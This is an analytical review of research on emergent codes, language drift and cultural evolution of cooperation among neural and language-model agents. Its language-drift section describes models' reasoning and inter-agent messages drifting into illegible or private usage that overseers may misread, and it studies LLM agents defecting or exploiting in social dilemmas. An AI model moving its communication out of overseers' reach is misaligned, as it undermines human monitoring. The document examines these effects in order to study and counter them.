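The predators' messages were hard to study separately from their movements. Many later experiments use a referential game, in which the only task is to identify something.

1. The program picks a target object, such as a blue circle, and several other objects as distractors.
2. The sender, a neural network, sees the target and emits a short string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary.
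3. The receiver, another network, gets the string and sees the target among the distractors, without knowing which is which.
4. The receiver chooses an object.
5. A learning algorithm adjusts both networks to make correct choices more likely in future.

At the start, the symbols mean nothing, and with three distractors the receiver picks the right object a quarter of the time. By chance, the sender may emit one symbol slightly more often for blue objects, and the receiver may choose blue objects slightly more often when it gets that symbol. These rounds succeed a little more often than others, so learning strengthens both tendencies. This avoids the lock-in that kept some robot colonies on the worse signal.

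When the same two agents play together for their whole lives, only individual learning takes place. They can settle on any code they can both manage, however irregular, because no other agent ever has to learn it.

### Removing agents at random, by age or by score

In *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020) started from this shortcoming and wanted the agents' codes to be learnable by each new generation as well as useful, as human languages must be. They therefore periodically replaced some of the senders and receivers in a population with untrained agents. In different runs, they replaced agents chosen at random, the oldest agents, or those with the lowest fitness.

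Comparing these rules separates the effect of turnover from the effect of selection, which a single breeding experiment would not do. Random removal is the neutral control. If a population with random removal does better than one with no replacement, the gain comes from turnover. Only the further gain from removing the lowest scorers is evidence for selection among agents.

Selection did not improve performance on the task. The populations that lost their oldest agents did slightly better than the others, with success above 95%. The code became easier for newcomers to learn only when Dagan and colleagues removed the agents with the lowest fitness. They also measured the structure of the codes, but they report it for each removal rule only in graphs, without the figures needed for an exact comparison.

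The result on learning is weaker than it looks. The fitness measure included how quickly an agent learned, so ease of learning was part of what was selected for, not an unexpected benefit. The graph of newcomers' progress also omits the other two rules, which makes the size of the difference hard to judge. Still, there is a plausible mechanism. An agent that uses symbols in its own way scores badly and gives newcomers confusing examples, so removing it leaves a more consistent code for the next arrival to learn.

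### Codes whose parts carry meaning

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. English is largely compositional, so someone who understands "blue square" and "purple triangle" also understands "purple square". Four colours, four shapes and four styles can be combined into 64 objects. A newcomer has to learn 64 names if the code gives each object an unrelated name, but only 12 if the code is compositional, one for each colour, shape and style.

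A steady flow of newcomers should favour compositional codes. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, using 64 objects and a variant of the referential game. One agent sees the object, and the other, which does not, has to report two of its attributes, such as shape and colour. They exchange single symbols over two rounds, and both earn a reward only if the two reported attributes are right.

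The researchers kept five agents of each type. After every 25,000 rounds of training, they replaced one agent of each type with an untrained one. Their three rules for choosing which agent to remove were nearly the same as those of Dagan and colleagues: a random agent, the oldest, or the least accurate four times out of five and a random one otherwise. For comparison, they trained populations without replacement for just as long.

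To test for compositionality, Cogswell and colleagues withheld every object with certain pairs of attributes, such as red and solid, and then asked the agents about those objects. Replacing agents raised accuracy on them from 13% to 46% in the best configuration, while guessing both attributes would succeed about 6% of the time. The improvement over populations without replacement was statistically significant for every kind of agent they tried. The agents did best in a setting that Cogswell and colleagues call extreme, where the answering agent had only four symbols and could not remember its previous answer.

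The choice of removal rule made no large or consistent difference to accuracy, even though it also determines which agents remain to teach newcomers. However, sixteen runs per condition could easily miss a modest effect. Each run had seven replacements. Removing the oldest agent eliminates all five founders of each type by the fifth replacement, whereas random removal leaves an average of about one founder in five at the end. The least accurate agent is probably most often a recent arrival, because recent arrivals have had the least time to learn, so removing it may keep several veterans in place.

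When agents are removed at random, the gain must come from changes during copying, which are the second term of Price's equation, and from what the survivors keep learning. A newcomer is likely to misremember an irregular code but can reconstruct a regular one from a few examples, so imperfect learning tends to make codes more regular. This works like a mutation bias that happens to be useful. An experimenter who had run only the version that removed the least accurate agents could easily have credited selection for the improvement.

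Cogswell and colleagues also checked that newcomers inherited the code rather than reinventing it. In one run, a newcomer and an older agent described objects in almost the same way, and both agents' descriptions led to errors on green circles, purple circles and red triangles. Shared mistakes are good evidence of copying because the reward encourages correct answers but not any particular mistake.

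In one code from the eighth generation of a run, the answering agent named the shape in the first round and the colour in the second when the task was to report both.

| Symbol | Meaning in the first round | Meaning in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Circle | Red |
| 1 | Star | Purple |
| 2 | Square | Green |
| 3 | Triangle | Blue |

A blue circle was therefore "0 3", whatever its style.

Accuracy on new combinations is an indirect and possibly poor measure of this kind of structure. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, found no correlation between how compositional a code was and how well it handled new combinations. Agents trained on enough different objects learned to describe new ones even when their codes had little visible structure. The rise to 46% therefore does not by itself show that the codes became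 more compositional, although the code in the table clearly was. Chaabouni and colleagues also found that more compositional codes were easier for new learners to pick up, even when the learners' networks were designed differently from the original agents'. This supports the idea that turnover favours structure because structure is easier to learn.

Language models already start with a compositional language, so turnover among agents has less to add. A more pressing concern is whether the models will keep that language.

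### Why a code can work and remain unreadable

In the code for shapes and colours, the use of 0 for circle is arbitrary. Four symbols can stand for four shapes in 24 ways, and the same goes for the colours, so 576 codes would earn the same score, not counting those that give the colour first. Training settles on one of them by chance. An outsider can still decipher this compositional code by working out eight meanings, but that shortcut doesn't work for a code like the predators', where each symbol depends on the state of the whole board.

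Agents that begin with English can gradually lose its ordinary grammar and meaning, a process called language drift, because a score for completing the task does not distinguish between an English message and any other message that the receiver handles equally well. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the usual two stages of training. First, an agent learns to predict the next word of human text, so any departure from human usage counts as an error. Agents then talk to one another to complete a task, and training adjusts them to raise the task score. Drift occurs in this second stage because departures from human usage no longer count as errors.

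*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) documents language drift in a translation game. In such a game, one agent might translate a French sentence into English and another might translate that English into German, with only the German scored. The meaning should stay the same at every step, so researchers can check whether the intermediate message preserves it. When the agents trained on the reward alone, their messages drifted away from natural language. The messages became repetitive, and their word frequencies became more even than those of ordinary text.

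The researchers then added a second component to the reward, based on the probability a language model assigned to each message. This reduced the drift somewhat but did not preserve the meaning, and the agents overused common grammatical words. For someone overseeing the agents, this might be worse than obvious gibberish, because they are more likely to trust a message that looks like English. The researchers then constrained meaning as well as form.

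Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested a remedy for language drift that relies on generations of agents instead of extra rewards. They copy a student agent trained on human text to make a teacher, which trains briefly on the task. The student then learns to imitate a sample of the teacher's messages, and a copy of the improved student becomes the next teacher. In both a simple signalling game and a translation game with natural language, this method reduced drift and improved task completion compared with the baselines.

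This method also involves no competition, because there is a single line of agents. Each generation inherits what it can learn from a sample of the previous one's output. Presumably the teacher's eccentric usages are harder to learn from a sample than regular ones, so they disappear, much as irregular codes did under turnover. The method requires additional training, because each cycle trains one agent on the task and then another on the first one's messages. It also only slows the loss of ordinary language, since the procedure doesn't measure whether a person can still understand the result.

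Drift has since appeared in much larger models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a language model on problems with checkable answers and rewards only the final answer. The model's reasoning text is unconstrained, so it can depart from ordinary language without affecting the reward. The paper reports increasing drift in leading models, including ungrammatical and occasionally illegible passages. In one example, the words in a model's reasoning had also come to refer to different things, which is harder to notice than bad grammar.

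These are a model's notes to itself, not messages to another agent, so they are not direct evidence that teams of language models develop private codes. The mechanism should also apply, however, if a designer trains several models together and rewards only the team's final result. Like the reasoning text, the messages between models would then be rewarded only through that result, with the added complication that sender and receiver could drift together in their usage and still understand each other.

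A designer who evolves only prompts has less reason to worry about this route, because the models' internal connections do not change. But a rewritten rule can still introduce abbreviations and private labels, and penalising agents for using tokens would favour them. The newcomers in these experiments suggest a simple test of readability. The designer gives the team's messages to a person or model that has never worked with the team and checks whether the newcomer can do the receiver's job. A newcomer trained alongside the team would be unsuitable, because it might have learned the same private meanings.

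## Sharing norms passed between generations of language models

Language models can describe a behaviour to one another in plain sentences, which the robots and the agents in the referential games could not do. Researchers have used this ability to study norms, shared expectations about how members of a group should treat one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of agents play a game about generosity. They kept the richer half of each group and let new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Some groups became far more generous over ten generations, but it is much less certain that selection caused the change.

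### The donor game

Twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the program pairs them up, and one member of each pair (the donor) decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives. Roles alternate, so each agent is the donor in six of the twelve rounds.

In the sample prompt that Vallinder and Hughes print, the donor has 74 units and the recipient has 56. If the donor gives 30, the recipient gains 60, and their combined total rises from 130 to 160. But the donor now has 30 fewer units, and the recipient's next gift will normally go to someone else. An agent that cares only about the current round therefore gives nothing, and if every agent does this, each finishes with the 10 units it started with.

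The table shows the outcome when every donor gives the same share of its holdings throughout the game. Vallinder and Hughes state the figure for 100%, and the other figures follow from the game's rules.

| Share given by every donor | Average holding after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Gifts compound, so small differences in generosity produce much larger differences in final holdings. These holdings also depend on who receives last. If everyone gives half, the recipients in the final round end with 577 units and the donors with 211. To keep the order of roles from deciding which agents survived, Vallinder and Hughes ran the game twice in each generation, swapping the roles the second time, and averaged each agent's two results.

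### What a donor knows about its partner

The agents' instructions tell them to maximise their own units. Giving can still serve that goal if other agents are more generous to those who have given, which is called indirect reciprocity. Donors need some knowledge of a partner's past for this to work. Before deciding, each donor reads what share the recipient gave in the previous round and to whom, what share that agent had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. In the sample prompt, the recipient had given 60% to a second agent, which had earlier given 50% to a third, which had given 50% to a fourth.

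The simplest norm would be to give to those who gave and refuse the rest, which requires only the recipient's own record. Vallinder and Hughes cite a result from game theory that this norm withstands agents who never give if $qb > c$, where $q$ is the probability of knowing the recipient's record, $b$ is the benefit of a gift and $c$ is its cost. In their game $b = 2c$, so $q$ must exceed one half. However, while everyone is giving, agents that give to everybody do just as well as those that follow the norm. They can become so common that too few agents are left to refuse those who give nothing.

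More stable norms treat a refusal as justified if the refused agent had itself been stingy. A donor has to know how its partner's previous partner behaved to apply such a norm. Vallinder and Hughes chose the three-round record as the least information that would allow such a norm to appear.

They also write that no agent meets the same partner twice, which would prevent agents from repaying favours directly. This can't be literally true with twelve agents and twelve rounds, since each agent has only eleven possible partners. Perhaps they mean that no agent gives to the same recipient twice.

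### How new agents learn a strategy

After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survive, and six new ones replace the others. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and final scores and is prompted to modify this advice to create its own strategy. It reasons briefly, then states its strategy in one sentence and follows it throughout the game.

The agents therefore differ only in one sentence. Each new agent inherits from up to six parents, and the model that will play the game also produces the mutations. Unlike random bit flips, these mutations come from a model that has been given the rules and told that only the better half of the agents will survive.

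Selection acts on individual agents. Each run contains a single group, so groups don't compete and the between-group term of the two-level Price equation is zero. Selection can therefore increase generosity only if generous agents finish richer than stingy ones in the same group, which depends on how well the other agents reward them.

### Three models and fifteen runs

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All twelve agents in a run used the same model. The companies have since replaced all three models.

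Cooperation increased over generations with Claude, did not increase reliably with Gemini, and fell with GPT-4o. In a short conference version under the same title, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plot average holdings on scales of up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the average share agents gave rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

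Claude's agents developed strong cooperation in only three of their five runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a certain level of initial generosity to avoid widespread refusal. That is plausible, but even if the starting level made no difference, the three successful runs would have the three most generous starts one time in ten. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed. GPT-4o's holdings declined in all five runs, but only slightly in absolute terms.

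Changing the multiplier on gifts from 2 to 1.5 or 3 left the pattern the same. Limiting the record to the recipient's latest gift weakened the rise with Claude and eliminated any rise with Gemini.

The strategies help explain how Claude's agents became so rich. One from the first generation starts by giving 40%, then gives the average of the three shares in the partner's record, within limits of 10% and 70%. It would give the partner in the sample prompt 53%. One from the tenth generation starts by giving 62%, then takes a weighted average of the three shares, with 76% of the weight on the partner's own gift, 19% on the next agent's and 5% on the last one's. It adds 19 percentage points to that average and caps the result at 89%. Leaving aside some small adjustments, it would give the same partner 77%. If all agents follow a rule like this, each gives more than it has recently seen others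 give, so gifts rise within a single game until they reach the cap.

The later strategy also uses a separate formula for partners that gave less than 24%, under which a partner that gave 10% would receive 33%. But it makes no allowance for partners that gave little because the recipient was stingy. Whenever the weighted average applies, a stingy second agent lowers the gift, so a partner that gave little to a stingy agent receives less than one that gave equally little to a generous agent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the longer record may have helped because it allowed more complex norms, or because agents could learn from it how generous the group was in general. This strategy fits the second explanation better.

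The strategy also has a clause that raises gifts in the final 14% of rounds. The agents do not know how many rounds there are, so the clause never takes effect. Another strategy from the tenth generation is meant to change at round 15, but the game has only 12 rounds. Since such clauses don't affect the score, newcomers may keep copying and elaborating them.

### An option to punish

In a variant of the game, donors could also spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Experiments with people have found that this kind of costly punishment can support cooperation.

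Average holdings rose further with Claude, and more of its runs improved over the generations. Holdings fell substantially with Gemini, whose agents destroyed much of what the group had by punishing in 14.29% of encounters. Holdings changed little with GPT-4o, whose agents punished in 1.65% of encounters.

Claude's agents punished in 0.06% of encounters. With two games per generation, five runs contain 7,200 encounters, so this comes to about four punishments. So few punishments can hardly explain the improvement. The prompt warned each agent that others might punish it, and this threat may have been enough, or the mere mention of punishment may have changed the strategies the agents wrote. Results also varied so much between runs that the improvement over five runs could be luck.

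### Selection or rewriting

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for the differences between models. Claude's agents started out more generous, though not much more so than Gemini's. Claude's strategies may also have been better at withholding gifts from free riders, so that generous agents survived more often. Finally, there may be a mutation bias, with Claude tending to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them and GPT-4o tending to make them less so.

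Evidence for selection is modest. In Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six of the ten generations, which is little better than chance. For GPT-4o, the number was two. Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as quite weak. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were less generous, as mutation bias would predict.

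Even this comparison is complicated, because most of the strategies respond to what others do. An agent told to give what its partner gave plus 19 points will give more in a generous group than in a stingy one, even though its strategy is the same. Vallinder and Hughes therefore say that a proper test would compare newcomers' strategies against a fixed set of other players, which they did not do.

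They also ran no neutral control, which Pilgrim and colleagues cite as a reason for including one in their market experiment. In the donor game, a neutral control would choose the six surviving agents at random. It would also have to hide or shuffle the scores shown beside their strategies, because a newcomer that sees the scores can favour the richest agent's advice even if the agents survived by chance.

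### Users who copy successful users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, removed the rewriting step. They asked six models to write strategies for three games in advance and to turn each strategy into a short program that chooses whether to cooperate or defect based on the game so far. The prompt named an attitude, either "collective" or "exploitative", without defining it. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each game.

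They then simulated 512 users, each with one of the twelve combinations of model and attitude. In every generation, the program draws random groups of either 4 or 64 users until each user has played four games of twenty rounds. The 64 users with the highest scores keep their combination and their strategy. Every other user copies the combination of another user, chosen with a probability proportional to that user's payoff. The copied combination has a 10% chance of mutating. The copier then draws a new strategy at random from the set for its combination, so it can inherit a model and an attitude but not the particular strategy that succeeded.

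In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The program doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all players, including those who kept their unit.

In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster. If enough do, everyone receives 2 units, and those who did not contribute keep 1 more. The group does best when exactly half contribute, since further contributions are wasted.

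In the last game, players share a resource such as a fishery. Each round, they harvest either moderately or intensively, and the remaining stock then regrows, though not always fully. If all players harvest moderately, a full stock recovers completely every round, and each player earns 2 units per round indefinitely. If all harvest intensively, each earns 4 units once and nothing afterwards, because the stock is gone.

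Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each game and group size. Each simulation ended when one combination reached 75% of the population, or after 200 generations. The last column in the table shows how far the final population got from the worst possible group outcome towards the best, as a share of the gap between them.

| Game | Group size | Combination that led at the end | Share of possible welfare |
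|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100 runs) | 20% |
| Collective risk | 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, both exploitative (50 runs each) | 52% |
| Shared resource | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, collective (91 runs) | 73% |
| Public goods | 64 | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100 runs) | 12% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100 runs) | 20% |
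| Shared resource | 64 | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (98 runs) | 5% |

Selection favoured cooperation only in small groups with a shared resource. In groups of four, no combination reached 75% in any of the 300 simulations, so the leads were less decisive than they appear from the counts. But in the public goods game with groups of 64, one combination took over in every run, after an average of 14 generations.

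Claude's exploitative strategies consistently defected, so they did well against anyone who contributed. When Willis and colleagues had groups made up only of these strategies play the public goods game, everyone defected and the group earned the minimum possible. Imitation had therefore spread the combination of Claude and exploitative strategies, which did worst once everyone adopted it.

Collective intentions did not guarantee a good result either. In the collective risk game, some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies assumed a rota, for instance that players with even numbers contribute in even rounds. The instructions had ruled out any such prior arrangement, and the other players did not know about the rota, so it was useless to the few strategies that followed it. These strategies then typically defected to punish the other players for missing their turns.

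### Why a norm can pay the group and still lose

The public goods game is the simplest example of how this happens. In a group of four, each contributed unit is doubled and split equally, so the contributor gets back half a unit. A player therefore gains half a unit by keeping the unit instead of contributing it, whatever the others do. Yet everyone earns 2 if all contribute and only 1 if nobody does. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back only about 0.03, so the gain from keeping the unit rises to about 0.97.

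As in the earlier example of honest reporting, the outcome depends on how the contributors are divided between groups. If one group of four has three contributors and another has one, contributors earn 1.25 on average and keepers earn 1.75, so a user who copies someone successful will usually copy a keeper. If all four contributors were in the same group, they would earn 2 each and the keepers 1, and imitation would spread contributing instead.

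Small groups can be this uniform by chance. If half of all users take the collective attitude, one in sixteen random groups of four consists entirely of such users, whereas a group of 64 practically never does. Willis and colleagues give this as one likely reason for the exception in the shared-resource game, along with that game's especially large gap between the earnings of cooperative and exploitative groups.

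In the donor game, generosity can benefit the giver in another way, because donors know which agent they are dealing with and can give less to one that gives little. In a group of 64, by contrast, a player who defects in response to free riding hurts contributors as well as free riders.

In a revised version of the experiment, Willis and colleagues replaced "exploitative" with "selfish", used several synonyms for each attitude, and tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They also varied a parameter $\beta$, which sets how strongly payoffs influence imitation. When $\beta$ is close to zero, a user copies another about half the time regardless of what either has earned, which provides a neutral control. When $\beta$ is large, users nearly always copy anyone who has earned more.

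| Game | Group size | Collective users, $\beta$ = 0.25 | Collective users, $\beta$ = 4 | Welfare, $\beta$ = 0.25 | Welfare, $\beta$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 53% | 18% | 71% | 49% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 26% | 24% | 67% | 56% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 61% | 12% | 83% | 94% |
| Public goods | 64 | 23% | 4% | 19% | 1% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 24% | 3% | 26% | 24% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 36% | 6% | 24% | 8% |

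This is better evidence than anything in the donor game that selection caused the change. The columns differ only in how much weight payoffs have in imitation, and when that weight increased, the collective attitude became much rarer in five of the six cases. Groups generally did worse as well.

In small groups with a shared resource, however, welfare rose even as the collective attitude nearly vanished. Selection there favoured Gemini with the selfish attitude, and welfare rose because Gemini's selfish strategies often began by cooperating. The leading model also depended on the competition. Under strong selection in groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with the selfish attitude was now the leading combination in all three games, with 61% to 93% of users.

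These simulations assume that users can see one another's earnings and switch products freely. They also leave out communication, which might help small groups agree on a rota. Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of risk rather than a forecast.

In theory, boundaries between groups can also protect a norm whose benefits appear only in the long run. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of people using AI, with no language-model agents. Some people have AI produce most of their work, which raises their skill quickly but makes everyone's results more alike. Others use it only for suggestions, which helps them less at first but preserves the variety from which later improvements come. When anyone can copy anyone, people who have AI do most of their work take over the population. When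 people mostly copy members of their own group, groups that use AI for suggestions have time to overtake the others, which then imitate them. In 100 runs at each setting, this happened only when more than about 90% of copying took place inside the group. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical validation.

A designer can also change the game so that cooperating benefits the individual. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, reports that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they face only once, whether or not they reason before answering. It compares four remedies: repeating the game, giving players reputations, letting them delegate decisions to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts for payments that depend on the outcome. Contracts and mediation worked best among capable models. A contract that makes free riders pay for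 what they take removes the advantage they would otherwise have when agents are scored individually.

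## Written rules bred for a small society of agents

In the donor game, each agent wrote its own one-sentence strategy and competed with the others to pass it on. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) gave every agent in a group the same list of rules, scored the group as a whole, and bred the list, so rules differed only between groups, as genomes did in the colonies of cloned robots. They call the list a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a method of training a single language model on written principles. Their best list scored more than twice as high as an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. It is unclear how much of that gain came from selection. In a follow-up study, a constitution bred the same way did harm once the payoffs changed.

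### Six agents and two building projects

The agents live on a 6-by-6 grid for 40 turns. Three of them need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 of gems to build a market. Each agent sees only its own square and the eight around it. Every turn, it either moves a square, gathers a unit, deposits what it carries, gives something to another agent, sends a message, attacks, steals or rests. An attack kills its target one time in four.

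Every ten turns, an "Overseer" built into the program removes the agent that has deposited the least so far, so four of the six are eliminated however well they all work. Because survival depends on rank, an agent can save itself by holding back a rival as well as by working harder. The surviving agents are not copied into the next round of the search, which inherits only the constitution.

Kumar and colleagues score each game with

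$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

Here $P$ (productivity) is the average completed fraction of the two projects, $V$ is the fraction of the six agents alive at the end, and $C$ is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. At most two agents outlive the Overseer, so $V$ cannot exceed a third and $S$ cannot exceed 0.6.

Any group that avoids killing its own members gets the full 0.1 for survival. The score therefore mostly measures building, with a penalty for fighting. Ten attacks lower the score as much as a drop of 40 percentage points in productivity, and further attacks don't lower it any more. Kumar and colleagues define success as finishing both projects with at least one survivor on each team, but $S$ has no term for which team the survivors belong to.

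### Three islands of ten constitutions

Kumar and colleagues ran the search with OpenEvolve, an open-source program that has a language model rewrite text or code and keeps the versions that score well. They started from a hostile constitution with three rules: sabotage the other team, hoard resources, and put your own survival first. They used this constitution, which scored zero, to start three separate populations, called islands, each with room for ten constitutions. Every island went through the same steps in each of 30 iterations.

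1. The program picks a parent. It takes one of the best constitutions 30% of the time, favours high scorers 60% of the time, and picks at random 10% of the time.
2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that also plays all six agents, receives the parent with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and a request to improve it.
3. The program plays two games under the new constitution and averages the scores.
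4. It sorts constitutions into cells by their number of rules and their score, and keeps the new one if its cell is empty or if it beats the occupant.

Every five iterations, each island copies its two best constitutions to the next island. The separation gives different kinds of rules time to develop before one takes over every island. The whole search tests about 90 candidates in 180 games.

The fighting had stopped by the fourth iteration, but the agents still completed only 9% of their projects. The best score reached 0.254 at iteration 11, 0.517 at iteration 18 and 0.577 at iteration 23. Kumar and colleagues then compared the winning constitution with three others, running ten games under each.

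| Constitution | Projects completed | Conflict ($C$) | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 26% | 100% | 0.000 |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 30% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 51% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution has seven rules, in order of priority:

1. If you carry a resource your team needs, deposit it immediately, without moving or gathering on that turn.
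2. Keep your deposits above those of your lowest team-mate.
3. If you carry nothing your team needs and are standing on something it does need, gather it.
4. Move towards the resource your team is shortest of.
5. Give any surplus to a nearby team-mate.
6. Broadcast a message only if you find a square with at least two needed units.
7. Do not attack or steal unless someone attacked you on the same turn.

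Kumar and colleagues attribute the result to how specific these rules are. "Be helpful" could mean gathering, sharing or announcing a find, and its interpretation varied between runs, with scores from 0.15 to 0.35. The top rule, which they call "Deposit First", specifies an action and when to take it. This explanation seems right, if incomplete, but the second rule cannot work for every agent, since some agent always has the fewest deposits.

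### How much credit selection deserves

Like the donor game experiment, the search had no neutral control. The rewriting model received each parent's results along with the request for improvements, so its informed revisions alone could have raised the scores. The rising score curve doesn't help settle this, because it plots the best score found so far, which can never fall.

Kumar and colleagues varied only the number of islands in the search. Three searches with one island reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, while two with three islands reached 0.577 and 0.530. They conclude that having several islands helps the search escape poor solutions. Five runs are too few to establish this, especially since the best single-island search beat one of the three-island searches. A three-island search also tests three times as many candidates per iteration, although the one that reached 0.530 stopped after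 11 iterations, so it tested only about as many in total as a full single-island search. An early attempt with five islands, which exchanged half their constitutions at each migration, converged too early.

The spread shows that the rewriting model could not simply write good rules when asked. One single-island search got stuck on a constitution under which 65% of agents' actions were messages and gifts. Some combination of variety, testing and luck made a difference, though these runs cannot show how much each contributed.

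The comparison puts Claude at a disadvantage. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but $S$ does not appear in the prompt they print. The prompt describes the game as having "no explicit winner" and leaves open whether the teams will finish their projects. It also limits agents to carrying one unit at a time, while the description of the environment includes no such limit. Claude had one attempt and no test games, while the search had 90 candidates. To measure what selection adds, they could have asked Claude for 90 constitutions and kept the best, or let it revise a single one after seeing the results.

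The search picked this constitution based on two of the ten games behind the figure of 0.556. A candidate that wins partly by luck tends to do worse when tried again, so these two games probably overstate its performance. They averaged 0.577, so the other eight averaged about 0.551. The correction is tiny compared with the lead over Claude's rules. A bigger concern is that the settings for the grid list a single random seed, so the rules may have been tested only on the layout used to evolve them.

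The reported productivity is also impossible under the stated rules. The Overseer removes an agent every ten turns, so the group has only 180 actions. Each act of gathering yields one unit, and the two projects need 300. Agents that did nothing but gather could therefore supply at most 60% of the units needed, yet the evolved constitution supposedly achieved 91%. The simulation must have differed from its description, perhaps by letting agents gather several units at once. If all four constitutions faced the same simulation, their ranking can still be right, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

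### Whether less talk is better

Kumar and colleagues were most surprised by how little the agents communicated under the evolved rules. Social actions made up 0.9% of the total, compared with 62.2% under "helpful, harmless, honest". The researchers argue that agents following the same strict rules can predict one another and so have little need to talk.

A simpler explanation is that every agent had one action per turn, so an agent that announced a find could not also pick it up in the same turn. In an example from the paper, an agent following "be honest" holds a unit of wood and spends its turn broadcasting where the wood came from.

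If silence came with better coordination, each productive action (gathering, depositing, or moving towards a resource) should have achieved more. A rough test is to divide the share of the projects that was completed by the share of actions that were productive.

| Constitution | Productive actions | Social actions | Projects completed | Completed ÷ productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 24.8% | 62.2% | 30% | 1.2 |
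| Written by Claude | 36.7% | 54.7% | 51% | 1.4 |
| Evolved | 84.1% | 0.9% | 91% | 1.1 |

Productive actions achieved no more under the evolved rules than under the talkative ones, so on these figures the entire gain came from having more working turns. In a separate breakdown in the same paper, social actions account for only about 43% under "helpful, harmless, honest", and productive ones for 30% to 40%. By those numbers, working turns rose about 2.3-fold and output about threefold, so better coordination may explain some of the gain.

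The "social" category also includes giving resources to another agent, as well as talking. Kumar and colleagues describe a failed constitution, "Altruistic Helper", that scored 0.22 because agents kept passing resources around instead of depositing them. Many of the social actions lost in the fall from 62.2% to 0.9% may therefore have been gifts.

The course of the search suggests the same. Between iterations 11 and 18, the share of projects completed rose from 31% to 83%, while social actions fell only from 33% to 25% of turns. When social actions later fell to 0.4%, completion rose by another 12 percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came while agents still spent a quarter of their turns on social actions. However, these constitutions came from different islands and do not form a single line of descent.

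Silence is best understood as a correlated trait. The score did not count messages, but each message took a turn that could have been spent building, so selecting for building also selected against talking. The rewriting step may also have discouraged messages, since the request for improvements included the question "Are agents wasting turns?" Without a neutral control, nobody can say how much selection and rewriting each contributed.

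The fifth rule, about sharing surplus, had almost no effect on behaviour. Gifts and broadcasts together made up 0.9% of the 180 actions in a game, which is fewer than two per game for all agents combined. Copying a winning text also preserves its useless sentences, and this rule was probably one of them, although Kumar and colleagues do not report testing the rules by deleting them one at a time.

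### Bred rules against voted rules

Three of the same researchers then asked whether agents could do as well by making their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared groups with no constitution, groups that voted on one, and groups that received an evolved one. The voting groups began with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which the group voted on without debate. Amendments with more votes for than against took effect. The evolved rules stayed fixed throughout.

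All the agents were again copies of GPT-OSS-120B, in groups of six with an Overseer. Each kind of group played each of three games ten times. The games were the grid, now lasting 80 turns, a public goods game, and a trading game in which agents with private stocks and private goals exchanged goods in pairs.

| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
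| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly did best on the grid and in the public goods game. Voted rules did better than no rules on the grid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). In trading, no differences were significant.

On the grid, groups with evolved rules completed 92% of their projects and never fought, while voting groups completed 70% and groups without rules 62%. Every agent died in every run, because an Overseer that removes one agent every ten turns eliminates a group of six by turn 60. Survival therefore added nothing to any group's "stability" score, so the maximum was 0.5, and a group whose agents had all died could score within 0.05 of that maximum.

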